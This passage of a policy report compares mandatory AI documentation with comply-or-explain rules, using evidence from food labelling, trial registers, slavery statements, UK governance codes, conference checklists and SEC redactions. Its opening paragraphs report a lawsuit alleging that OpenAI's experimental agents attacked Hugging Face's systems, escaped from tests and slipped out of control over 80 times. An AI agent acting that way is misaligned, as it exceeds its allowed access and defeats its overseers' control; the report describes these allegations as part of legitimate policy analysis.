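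California has since acted against OpenAI over a different issue. In late September, the state served a subpoena about an attack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face's systems, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its introduction discusses agents that escaped from tests and does not mention the missing tiers. There appears to have been no ruling on the tiers as of early December 2026.

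The complaint shows how little a published document may reveal. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) carried no reply. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Some kinds of deception by a model count separately. Many of the 80 episodes may not have met either definition.

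Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". That freedom gives companies a reason to promise less. The Midas Project would have had no complaint about tiers if OpenAI had never mentioned them, and a cautious lawyer would advise the next company to write "may" where OpenAI wrote "will".

### Salad dressing, clinical trials and slavery statements

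AI mandates are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on readers, but other fields have had them for decades.

Until 1994, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition information on most products. A law passed in 1990 then made a standard label compulsory. In a study published in 2000, the economist Alan Mathios estimated the law's effect on salad dressing sales, using supermarket checkout records from before and after the change, data on each dressing's fat content, and a statistical model of shoppers' choices. Before labels were compulsory, every low-fat dressing in his data had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Once all of them had labels, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of sales.

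That result fits the theory of trusting readers. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, they would have learned nothing new from the label and sales would not have fallen. The mandate worked even though labelling was cheap and honest producers were already doing it. However, Americans were also growing more wary of fat in those years, which could account for part of the fall. A before-and-after study of a national law can't rule this out by comparison with a group the law didn't affect, because there is no such group.

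A fat label has advantages that most AI documents lack. It must state the amount of fat in grams in a fixed format, shoppers can see it when they buy, and any laboratory can check the number. It also leaves almost no room for boilerplate.

In clinical trial reporting, the required field is precise but enforcement is weak. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting their main data. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results had come due since the government tightened its rules.

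| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Companies met the deadline more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so effort and staffing probably mattered as well as concealment. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any when the study appeared. A 2015 study had found that only about 13% of some 13,000 trials reported within a year. Reporting probably improved after the rules became clearer, though the two groups of trials aren't strictly comparable.

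These counts were possible because researchers enter a trial in the register before they know its result, so an outsider can list every overdue result. The EU has no comparable public list of models whose developers must publish a training-data summary, so AIAL had to search for them and ask readers to point out any it had missed.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is the closest parallel to SB 53. It requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. A director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its home page. But the Act only lists six topics that the statement "may include", among them the company's policies, its checks on suppliers and the places where the risk is highest, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

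An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the businesses covered were not complying at all. Ministers could seek a court order against them but had never done so. A 2022 report by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, found that about one in ten of the 100 large listed companies it sampled had no statement. Only about a third of the existing statements were clear and easy to read. The government said in 2020 that it would make the topics compulsory, which requires new legislation.

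Compulsory topics may not be enough either. Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 requires companies to cover certain topics, but it began without financial penalties. In 2022, a group of Australian human rights organisations and academics examined 102 companies' statements and found that 77% failed to cover everything the law required. The group had chosen industries with known problems, such as rubber gloves from Malaysia, so the figure probably overstates the failure rate across the economy.

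Both slavery laws and the AB 2013 summaries are evidence that mandates can produce boilerplate. This is a problem with duties to "describe" an approach, but mostly not with duties to report a figure. A mandate can also lead a developer to learn something new, since a company can't report its energy use to the AI Office without first measuring or estimating it.

### Small and open developers

Writing a basic model card takes about 40 minutes when the developer already has the facts, but a lone developer may have no lawyer to say whether a law applies and no money for new tests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address this by exempting nearly all developers. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from the technical documentation requirement, on the reasoning that anyone can inspect a model with public weights. It still requires the training-data summary, because weights don't reveal what a model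 learned from. The Commission's guidelines also exempt most people who adapt an existing model, since they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

Popular AI points out that AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for open models, and that it applies to free products and to people who substantially modify someone else's system. The law would seem to require a summary on 12 topics from a student who fine-tunes a chatbot and posts it for public use. The student could say little about the original training data if the first developer had kept it secret. Enforcement against students is unlikely, but a law does not set a norm well if thousands of people break it without noticing.

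Most of the missing and empty cards on Hugging Face belong to developers exempt under the thresholds, so a mandate limited to big companies will barely change fill rates there. Few people use these developers' models, which makes the gap less important.

Large companies complain more about duplication than about the work itself. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid rules that duplicate or conflict with those of similar democracies, and noted that it had just agreed to sign the EU code. The problem seems manageable, since OpenAI wrote one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both sets of rules. But the confusion over the document's risk tiers suggests that combining the two can make it unclear which law each promise is meant to satisfy.

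### Trade secrets

Fear of helping rivals is one of the better-supported reasons developers leave out details of training data and computing power, so this objection to mandatory disclosure deserves a serious answer. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has pressed it hardest, suing California at the end of 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI says that forcing it to reveal them amounts to taking its property, and that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial list of sources.

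In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but as PPC Land explains, a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, and xAI had not. The broad summary xAI has already published seems to reveal very little, so xAI's claim depends on California later requiring more.

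Lawmakers can protect secrets by asking for ranges, as AB 2013 and the EU template do, or by sending details only to a regulator, as the EU's technical documentation does. SB 53 also allows companies to redact trade secrets if they describe and justify what they removed. All three approaches give readers less information. A wide range may be useless, and customers can't compare two models using documents that only a regulator can see. Confidential filing makes the most sense when an expert has to interpret the answer anyway.

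### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so the First Amendment applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests a court might use, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
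| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and asks for no more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that California is trying to influence what its models say by exposing the data behind them. Bernal disagreed, because the law says nothing about what a model may produce and gives customers facts they might use to choose between products. Someone buying a model for medical work, for example, might want to know whether its training included medical data. He therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech.

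But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, because it follows the vague phrase "high-level summary" with a list of required topics.

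xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal is only about whether to block it temporarily.

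Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. It adds that even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which opposes xAI's suit, expects the courts to lean towards California, but warns that transparency laws could stop and restart unpredictably if companies keep asking for injunctions. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California. It argues that governments need room to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, and that the companies building AI systems shouldn't decide alone what the public learns.

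Earlier Ninth Circuit cases suggest which fields are safest. In 2019 the court upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation guidelines for mobile phones. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, though it suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products pose to children, because this made businesses give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

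By that standard, a requirement to disclose the size of a dataset or the energy used in training is easier to defend than a requirement to assess bias. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework resembles a duty to publish existing policies, so the freedom it leaves companies may help the law in court, even though it also lets them make vague promises. The law's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk is harder to defend, because a company has to make a judgement about a contested danger to write one.

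## Comply or explain: how it works and how well companies explain

Developers sometimes have a good reason to leave a field empty, such as when a test makes no sense for their model. Comply or explain allows for these cases, which a mandatory minimum handles badly. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from corporate governance (how company boards are chosen and run), where the rule is more than 30 years old.

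### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 Code

Comply or explain began as a response to company failures in Britain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* explains that investors lost confidence when Coloroll, a wallpaper group, and Polly Peck, a conglomerate, suddenly collapsed after publishing healthy-looking accounts. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The Cadbury Committee's *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) included a code of best practice for boards. The Stock Exchange let listed companies depart from the code but required them to state whether they followed it and give reasons where they did not.

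Large investors arranged early on to have these statements reviewed. In April 1994, *Cadbury Code* (1994), a circular to investment managers, announced that their association was reviewing the top 500 companies' statements and would report to members every two months.

The Combined Code replaced Cadbury's code in 1998, according to Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice*, and later became the UK Corporate Governance Code. The current version, from 2024, took effect in January 2025. Every company must apply its broad principles but may depart from its more detailed provisions if it explains why. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes that a new principle requires boards to explain departures clearly.

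More than 50 countries have copied Cadbury's approach, and British regulators are still extending it. In September 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, adopted it for listed companies' sustainability reports (Wright, 2026, *FCA moves to ‘comply or explain’ approach for UK sustainability reporting*).

### Who enforces each step

The provision on how long a chair may serve shows how the rule works.

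| Step | Example | Who acts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | A chair should leave the board within nine years of joining it | The FRC writes it | Nobody, since a company may depart from it |
| Declared departure | "We did not comply with Provision 19" | The company's board | The FCA, through its Listing Rules |
| Reason | "Our chair is staying for an eleventh year to hand over to a successor" | The company's board | The Listing Rules require a reason, but nobody has to approve it |
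| Judgment | Accept the reason, question the board, vote against the chair or sell the shares | Shareholders | Nobody |

The checks get weaker from the second step on. A regulator can tell fairly easily whether a chair has served more than nine years, but whether the company was right to keep the chair is a matter of opinion, which the rule leaves to shareholders.

Auditors and the FRC provide only a limited check on explanations. Under the codes in force from 2003 to 2010, auditors had to review whether companies disclosed departures from nine provisions, but did not have to review the explanations. The FRC reads a random sample of 100 annual reports each year and publishes its findings. It usually names companies when it praises their explanations and quotes poor explanations anonymously, so a company risks little embarrassment by explaining badly. In 2012 the FRC rejected the idea that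 regulators should check explanations and said it preferred to rely on shareholders.

### Evidence in favour of the rule

The early results were good if the aim was to change what companies did. Conyon and Mallin (1997), in *A Review of Compliance with Cadbury*, found very high adherence to the code, and almost all companies had set up audit and remuneration committees. Cadbury gave much of the credit to the Stock Exchange's disclosure rule. Many boards apparently complied to avoid admitting a departure in public, but high adherence doesn't show whether the remaining companies explained their departures well.

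The best evidence that explained departures can be good for shareholders comes from Canada. Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored companies on 47 recommended practices. A company got 0 for departing from a practice without explanation, 1 for adopting it, and 2 for explaining how an alternative achieved the same goal. A company that adopted 40 practices, explained five alternatives and was silent on two would score:

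(40 × 1) + (5 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 50

A company that adopted all 47 would score only 47. This scoring method fitted the financial data better than the usual methods, though it seems an odd way to rank companies. Higher scores were strongly associated with a company's market value relative to its assets and weakly associated with its return on shareholders' equity. When Luo and Salterio gave explained alternatives no extra credit, the associations weakened or disappeared.

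Fewer than 7% of the Canadian companies adopted every practice, while about 45% adopted between 42 and 46 of them. That suggests many were departing from a few practices that suited them badly, such as having an independent chair in a country with a small pool of qualified directors. The study can't show that good explanations raise a company's value, because well-run companies may be better at both making money and writing reports.

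Explanations can also improve the code. The UK code once barred chairs from sitting on their company's remuneration committee. Many companies kept refusing to comply, and the body responsible for the code decided they were right and changed the provision. Under a strict mandate, those companies would have had to obey a poor rule or break the law.

The rule can also give companies time to comply. In 2018 the code added a provision that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of other staff. Many companies could not make this change at once because of existing contracts, and most of those in the FRC's 2020 sample had not yet made it for all their directors. By 2025 only three companies in the sample were still explaining a departure from the provision.

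### How good the explanations are

Most studies of the explanations are much less favourable. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) describes its 2020 review of 100 randomly chosen companies. The FRC found 74 departures and judged only four of the explanations, about 5%, high quality. Sixteen companies departed from the provision that a chair should be independent when appointed and not also be the chief executive, and none explained the departure satisfactorily. One said only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

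That sentence is boilerplate because almost any company that wanted to keep its chair could use it. The FRC expects a clear and persuasive explanation that gives the background, a convincing reason for the alternative, the risks and what the company is doing about them, and a date for complying if there is one. These criteria apply easily to AI documentation. Suppose the developer of ParcelSort, the invented email sorter, wrote "not tested, because we have no record of customers' first languages" in its blank row for results by group of writers.

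| What the FRC looks for | The short explanation | What a fuller one could add |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Given | How the developer obtained the emails |
| Reason for the alternative | Missing | "We tested 500 emails with common second-language errors instead, because we could identify those from the text" |
| Risks and what the company is doing about them | Missing | "The model may misfile more of these emails, so staff check one in ten" |
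| Date for complying | Missing | "We will test emails from volunteers by March" |

The short version tells readers why the row is empty but gives them no help in deciding whether to use the model.

The FRC sets a demanding standard and may grade strictly because it wants better explanations, but independent researchers using other methods have reached similar conclusions. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, examined 646 explanations from the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, in two periods. They assessed each explanation's location, completeness, length, readability and specificity, whether the company had copied it, and whether auditors had raised concerns.

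| | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies declaring a departure | 75% | 47% |
| Explanations at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Full explanations that identified the provision | Under 40% | About 60% |
| Average length | 74 words | 87 words |
| Under 30 words | 14% | 12% |
| General, inadequate or missing explanations | 55% | 60% |
| Concerns raised by auditors | None | None |

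Companies got better at the parts of an explanation that are easy to check, such as naming the provision, but not at giving reasons specific to themselves. In the later period, the 100 largest companies, which attract the most attention, gave specific explanations more often than the next 250. Both findings are consistent with companies explaining better where others are more likely to check.

Shrives and Brennan found little evidence that companies copy each other's explanations. They used plagiarism-detection software to check 32 explanations for combining the jobs of chair and chief executive. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but mostly because both repeated the wording of the code. Companies can evidently write vague boilerplate on their own.

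Comparing Britain and Germany helps show what a duty to give reasons adds. In *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) classified 708 departures declared by 257 large listed companies, mostly for 2005. British companies had to give reasons. German law then required German companies only to disclose the departure, although the German code recommended an explanation.

| | UK | Germany |
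|---|---|---|
| Companies declaring full compliance | 52% | 14% |
| Departures disclosed without a reason or a description of the alternative | 15% | 39% |
| "Empty" explanations | 9% | 9% |
| Reasons specific to the company's situation | About 50% | About 20% |

An empty explanation gives no actual reason. One German company, for example, said it had departed from a provision because it wished to maintain its existing practice. The share of empty explanations was about the same in Britain and Germany. It should have been much higher in Britain if the duty to explain there mainly produced boilerplate, so the duty seems to have drawn out some real reasons. The comparison is rough because the British companies were larger, had been subject to a code for a decade longer, and depended more on outside investors. Many of the German companies had a dominant family or other private shareholder who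 could ask the board directly.

Adding the second and third rows gives Seidl and colleagues' main result, that companies failed to justify almost a quarter of departures in the UK and almost half in Germany. This is considerably better than the FRC's figure of 5% for high-quality explanations suggests, because Seidl and colleagues counted whether a company gave any real reason, while the FRC asked whether the reason was convincing and complete. Together, the results suggest that most British companies gave a relevant reason, but very few gave a convincing and complete one.

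The problem extends beyond these two countries. Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the Uk*, analysed 237 annual accounts for 2005–2007 and found high compliance but insufficient explanations. Larger companies did better, as did companies in countries that had used the rule for longer. Experience with the rule may therefore help, but the British record suggests that it helps slowly. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that the regulator still found unexplained departures and boilerplate in its 2023 review, three decades after Cadbury.

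### Complying to avoid explaining

A company that doesn't want to explain can also comply with a provision that suits it badly, or claim to comply when it doesn't. In 2020, the FRC was concerned that more companies than expected claimed full compliance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2020). Some of the claims were false. Several companies had not acknowledged that their chair had served for more than nine years, and one of them had a chair who had been on the board for over 20 years.

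The number of companies declaring a departure then fell sharply, from 73 in a sample of 100 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, with a new sample of 100 each year (FRC, *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting*, 2025). The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the largest drop mainly to better compliance, as companies brought executive pensions into line. Fewer explanations can mean that companies are hiding departures, that they are following provisions for the sake of appearances, or that the rule has worked.

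The FRC nevertheless believes that appearances play a large part. In *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026), the FRC complains that some people have turned the code into "a compliance exercise, from which companies feel they cannot depart". When it announced the guidance in March, the FRC (2026) blamed a culture in which investors, their advisers and companies are suspicious of departures. Companies respond by declaring full compliance and writing boilerplate about it. The FRC asked investors, and the proxy advisers who recommend how to vote, to give credit for a good explanation.

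The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that 39 companies in the latest sample declared a departure, up from 25. If the true rate had stayed the same, two random samples of 100 would differ by this much only about 3% of the time, so the rise is probably not due to chance. But this was the first review under the 2024 Code, and the guidance came out too late to influence many of the reports. The FRC found that some explanations covered reasons, risks and timing well, but said quality was inconsistent and needed to improve.

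AI developers would find it even easier to comply on paper. A company either has an independent chair or doesn't, but a developer can claim to comply with a request to describe its model's limitations by writing that all models make mistakes. A developer could avoid explaining anything by filling every field with such sentences. Comply or explain therefore needs provisions precise enough for readers to tell when a developer hasn't followed one.

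### Why shareholders accept poor explanations

In theory, shareholders punish bad explanations by voting against directors or selling shares. In a 2006 article, Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code and found that their explanations were often brief and uninformative. Investors' tolerance seemed to depend on how well the shares had performed. MacNeil and Li suggested that investors were relying on the share price instead of judging the explanation.

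An investor who does this may be acting sensibly. Suppose a fund owns 0.5% of a company worth £2 billion. Studying a weak explanation and pressing the board to change course would cost the fund £20,000, and a better-run board would raise the company's value by 0.1%, or £2 million. The fund's share of that gain is only £10,000, so it does nothing, even though shareholders as a group would gain a hundred times the cost. A rising share price makes doing nothing even easier.

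A company's share price is a poor substitute for its explanation, because weak governance may do no visible harm for years. Polly Peck's published accounts, for example, looked healthy until shortly before the company collapsed.

Seidl and colleagues criticise MacNeil and Li's reading of the explanations as unsystematic and too sweeping. Share prices alone also can't show whether MacNeil and Li's conclusion is right, because the same pattern would appear if the departures had been good for the companies. A successful company might keep an unusual board because it works, and its shareholders might leave it alone for the same reason, which is close to what Luo and Salterio found in Canada.

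The FRC thinks shareholders are too suspicious of departures, while MacNeil and Li thought they were too lenient. Both can be right if shareholders react to whatever is easiest to observe. A proxy adviser can see at a glance that a company has departed from a provision, and anyone can look up the share price. Reading and judging the explanation takes much longer, so the explanation may have little influence on shareholders.

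### Who would judge the explanations for AI

No group that reads AI documentation is in quite the same position as shareholders in corporate governance, who own the company, can remove its directors, and lose money if it is badly run. Seidl and colleagues conclude that comply or explain needs powerful outside monitors, and say the lack of them is a likely reason other sectors had not adopted it.

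Business customers come closest, because they can demand answers before signing a contract. But they will probably care most about the fields that affect their own business. A bank that buys a chatbot has a strong interest in its error rate and little interest in what the developer paid the people who labelled the training data.

Individual users could stop using a model but seldom have time to read about it. A developer's shareholders have votes, but they may benefit from silence about copyright or energy use. Researchers and campaign groups read the documents closely, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's risk tiers. They can embarrass a company, but they can't vote against its directors or cancel a large contract. The people who may have the most at stake, such as an illustrator whose work is in the training data, often have no relationship with the developer.

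Benchmark performance is AI's counterpart to the share price. Customers may forgive a weak explanation for missing safety results if the model leads the benchmarks, just as investors may forgive a profitable company for keeping its chair too long. A regulator could judge the explanations instead, which is roughly what the EU has chosen to do.

### Versions in AI law

Three existing provisions let AI developers leave something out, or do it differently, if they justify it.

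| Provision | What it allows | What the developer must do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Redactions from documents that the law requires a developer to publish | Describe and justify each redaction, and keep the original for five years | Readers, and the Attorney General in an enforcement case |
| The EU's training-data template | Gaps in summaries for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | State and justify each gap | The European Commission's AI Office |
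| The EU's AI Act | Not following the code of practice or a harmonised standard | Show that it meets its legal duties by other adequate means | The European Commission |

SB 53 permits redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as possible without revealing the protected information. The law doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be. A note reading "figure removed to protect a trade secret" includes both a character and a justification, but is unlikely to convince a sceptical reader.

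The larger limitation is that the duty to justify redactions covers only what a company has written. SB 53 lets companies describe their approach to risk in general terms, so a developer that doesn't want to publish a threshold can leave it out of the document and have no redaction to justify. OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, were not redactions, so the duty did not require the company to explain them in its system cards.

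The EU template is narrower, but it applies the duty to a list of specific questions, so a gap is visible. Providers may leave a gap only for older models, and only if the information is unavailable despite their best efforts or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. For example, a company can say that it never recorded which websites it collected in 2021, but it can't leave out information just because it would rather not disclose it. The deadline for these older models has not yet passed, so it is too early to judge most of the explanations.

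The AI Act's route resembles comply or explain but is much stricter. A company that does not follow the code of practice still has to meet the same legal duties, and must show the Commission that its alternative is adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code, and warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both had to take this route for the parts they had not accepted.

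This settles who judges the explanations, since the Commission has experts, legal powers and a duty to check them. But the company explains itself to the regulator in private, so customers and researchers can't learn from its reasons or dispute them as shareholders can.

### Checklists that accept a reasoned "no"

Machine-learning researchers have used a version of comply or explain for several years. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to each paper. The 2024 version has 15 questions, such as whether the paper discusses its limitations, reports error bars and states how much computing power the experiments used. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. The conference rejects papers without a checklist, but under its instructions a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors may explain, for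 example, that they left out error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computing power.

Peer reviewers are much closer to ideal judges of an explanation than most shareholders are, because several reviewers with relevant expertise read each paper before publication and can recommend rejecting it.

Checklists have probably improved reporting. Joelle Pineau and colleagues studied the first NeurIPS checklist, introduced in 2019, and found that the share of accepted papers with published code rose from under half the year before to almost three-quarters. The conference also began encouraging code submission that year, so the checklist can't explain the whole increase. Researchers marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of the papers, which seems high in a field that relies so heavily on experiments. Some may have found that more comfortable than writing "no",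 much as some companies claim to comply with a provision they have departed from.

A larger study suggests why authors might avoid a "no". Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. After the checklist was introduced, papers reported more details such as model settings and validation performance. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Reviewers may have penalised honest admissions, or careful researchers may have done more of what the checklist asked and written better papers. In either case, an author who sees only the acceptance rates has a reason to answer "yes", regardless of any assurances in the instructions.

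Checking the answers is the hard part, because reviewers have many papers to read and authors fill in the form themselves. In 2024 Alexander Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could help. NeurIPS authors submitted 234 papers to an assistant that compared their checklist answers with the text and suggested improvements. More than 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, and a similar share expected to revise their paper or answers. The researchers also found that invented justifications could get past the assistant. A similar program could flag an AI developer's explanation if it has no date or mentions no risks, but would be much less reliable at detecting a false one.

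### Redacted contracts, before and after 2019

American securities law shows what changes when a regulator stops checking reasons in advance. Listed companies must publish their important contracts, but they may black out details such as prices or technical formulas. Until 2019 they first had to apply to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), give its staff the full contract and justify each redaction. If the staff objected, the company had to publish more.

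Since April 2019, companies have been able to redact most such details without applying first. They mark where text is missing and state on the first page that they left out information that meets the legal test. Originally, the information had to be not material to investors and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The SEC's staff may still ask for the full contract afterwards, and can require the company to publish what it should not have removed.

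The change made the public reason boilerplate, almost by design. The rule dictates what the statement has to cover, so every company that redacts a contract says much the same thing. Readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much, which is more than they would learn from a silent omission, but they don't learn why the company removed a particular figure.

Even under advance review, when a regulator could read everything they removed, some companies apparently cited competition when they also wanted to hide bad news. In a 2022 article, Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su examined companies' applications under this old system. They used unusually heavy short selling, in which traders bet that a share price will fall, to estimate how much bad news managers were withholding. Companies with more hidden bad news by this measure were more likely to ask for redactions, and those that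 did tended to perform worse later and had a higher risk of a share-price crash. The link was stronger where companies faced less risk of lawsuits and weaker outside monitoring. Short selling is only an indirect sign of what managers know, but the companies' later results support the interpretation.

It is harder to show how much worse this became after 2019. A better test than counting redactions is whether a redaction predicts bad news more strongly under the new system than under the old one. The count could rise without any increase in abuse, because honest companies that no longer had to spend time and legal fees on an application would also redact small secrets that had not been worth one before.

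SB 53 resembles the SEC's system after 2019 in that nobody reviews a developer's redactions before publication. It requires a more specific justification than the SEC does, and an investigator could compare that justification with the unredacted original, which the developer must keep for five years.

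## Which rule suits which field

Lawmakers and platforms can set different rules for different fields in the same document. They can require developers to state the licence, accept a reason in place of a missing test result, and leave newer questions to outside scorers. There are serious arguments for each rule, but they are stronger for some fields than for others.

### What supporters say

People who favour voluntary fields with outside scoring say that scores show what is possible. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company publishes something, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. Supporters also say that a score affects a company's reputation with recruits and regulators, and that detailed scoring shows it what to fix. Results from 2024 support them, since every company that the transparency index had also scored in 2023 published something new, according to Wan and colleagues.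 In its response to a draft of California's report on frontier AI, Anthropic predicted that transparency could push companies into "positive-sum competitions". Scorers can also change their criteria every year without new legislation, and they avoid the First Amendment problem because they compel nobody to speak. But companies can refuse to take part, or stop disclosing what they once published, as AI21 did.

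The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the law, cited the 2024 index, where developers averaged 34% on training data and 15% on downstream impact. SB 53 does not require developers to report on either of these areas.

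Some companies also want a mandate. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful. Under the light rule it proposes, the largest developers would publish a safety framework and system cards, redact sensitive details and certify their own compliance. Lying about compliance would be illegal. This would require little change from Anthropic, since it already published both documents. It would also leave companies free to weaken the commitments in those documents, as Anthropic did seven months later when it dropped its commitment to pause. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants to restrict that freedom by having the federal government hold published frameworks to minimum standards.

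The AI proposals closest to comply or explain don't use that term. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as that testers brought out the model's full abilities. A developer that couldn't justify them would have to halt development, a far harsher consequence than a British company faces for a poor explanation. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told the EU's AI Office that transparency is not "a one-size-fits-all approach", because different readers need different information. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules later. Developers' explanations would help regulators write those rules, because a regulator that reads many of them will learn which requirements developers can't reasonably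 meet.

### Five questions about a field

The choice of rule for a field depends on whether every developer has the information, whether the answer can take a standard form, whether someone can check it, whether publishing it causes harm, and whether a reader can judge an explanation for leaving it out.

| Field | Do developers have it? | Standard form? | Can anyone check it? | Harm from publishing? | Who could judge an explanation? | Most suitable rule |
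|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Anyone | None | Anyone | Mandatory |
| Intended use | Yes | Partly | Partly, against the developer's advertising and terms | Little | Customers | Mandatory, with specific questions |
| Training-data sources | Usually, for the original developer | Partly | Mostly a regulator or court | Lawsuits and help to rivals | A regulator | Mandatory public summary, details in confidence |
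| Computing power | Yes, for the original developer | Yes | Roughly, from chips and training time | Some help to rivals | A regulator | Mandatory, with a public range |
| Dangerous-capability results | Only if they ran the tests | Partly | Experts with access to the model | Possibly serious | Government testing institutes | Mandatory statement of what they tested; reasons for missing details |
| Energy use | Often only an estimate | Yes | Roughly, from computing power | Some help to rivals, bad publicity | Researchers | Mandatory figure or estimate |

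A mandate suits the licence field best because every developer knows the answer, anyone can check it, and publishing it does no harm. For fields where some developers lack the information, a mandate must either require them to measure it or accept "not measured" as an answer. When publishing an answer would cause harm, requiring developers to send it to a different reader is usually better than dropping the requirement.

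Comply or explain depends on the fifth question, and it can fail for training data. Copyright holders are among the most interested readers. They want better pay and more control over how others use their work, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. But a novelist can't judge a company's reason for withholding its sources without knowing whether their novel is among them.

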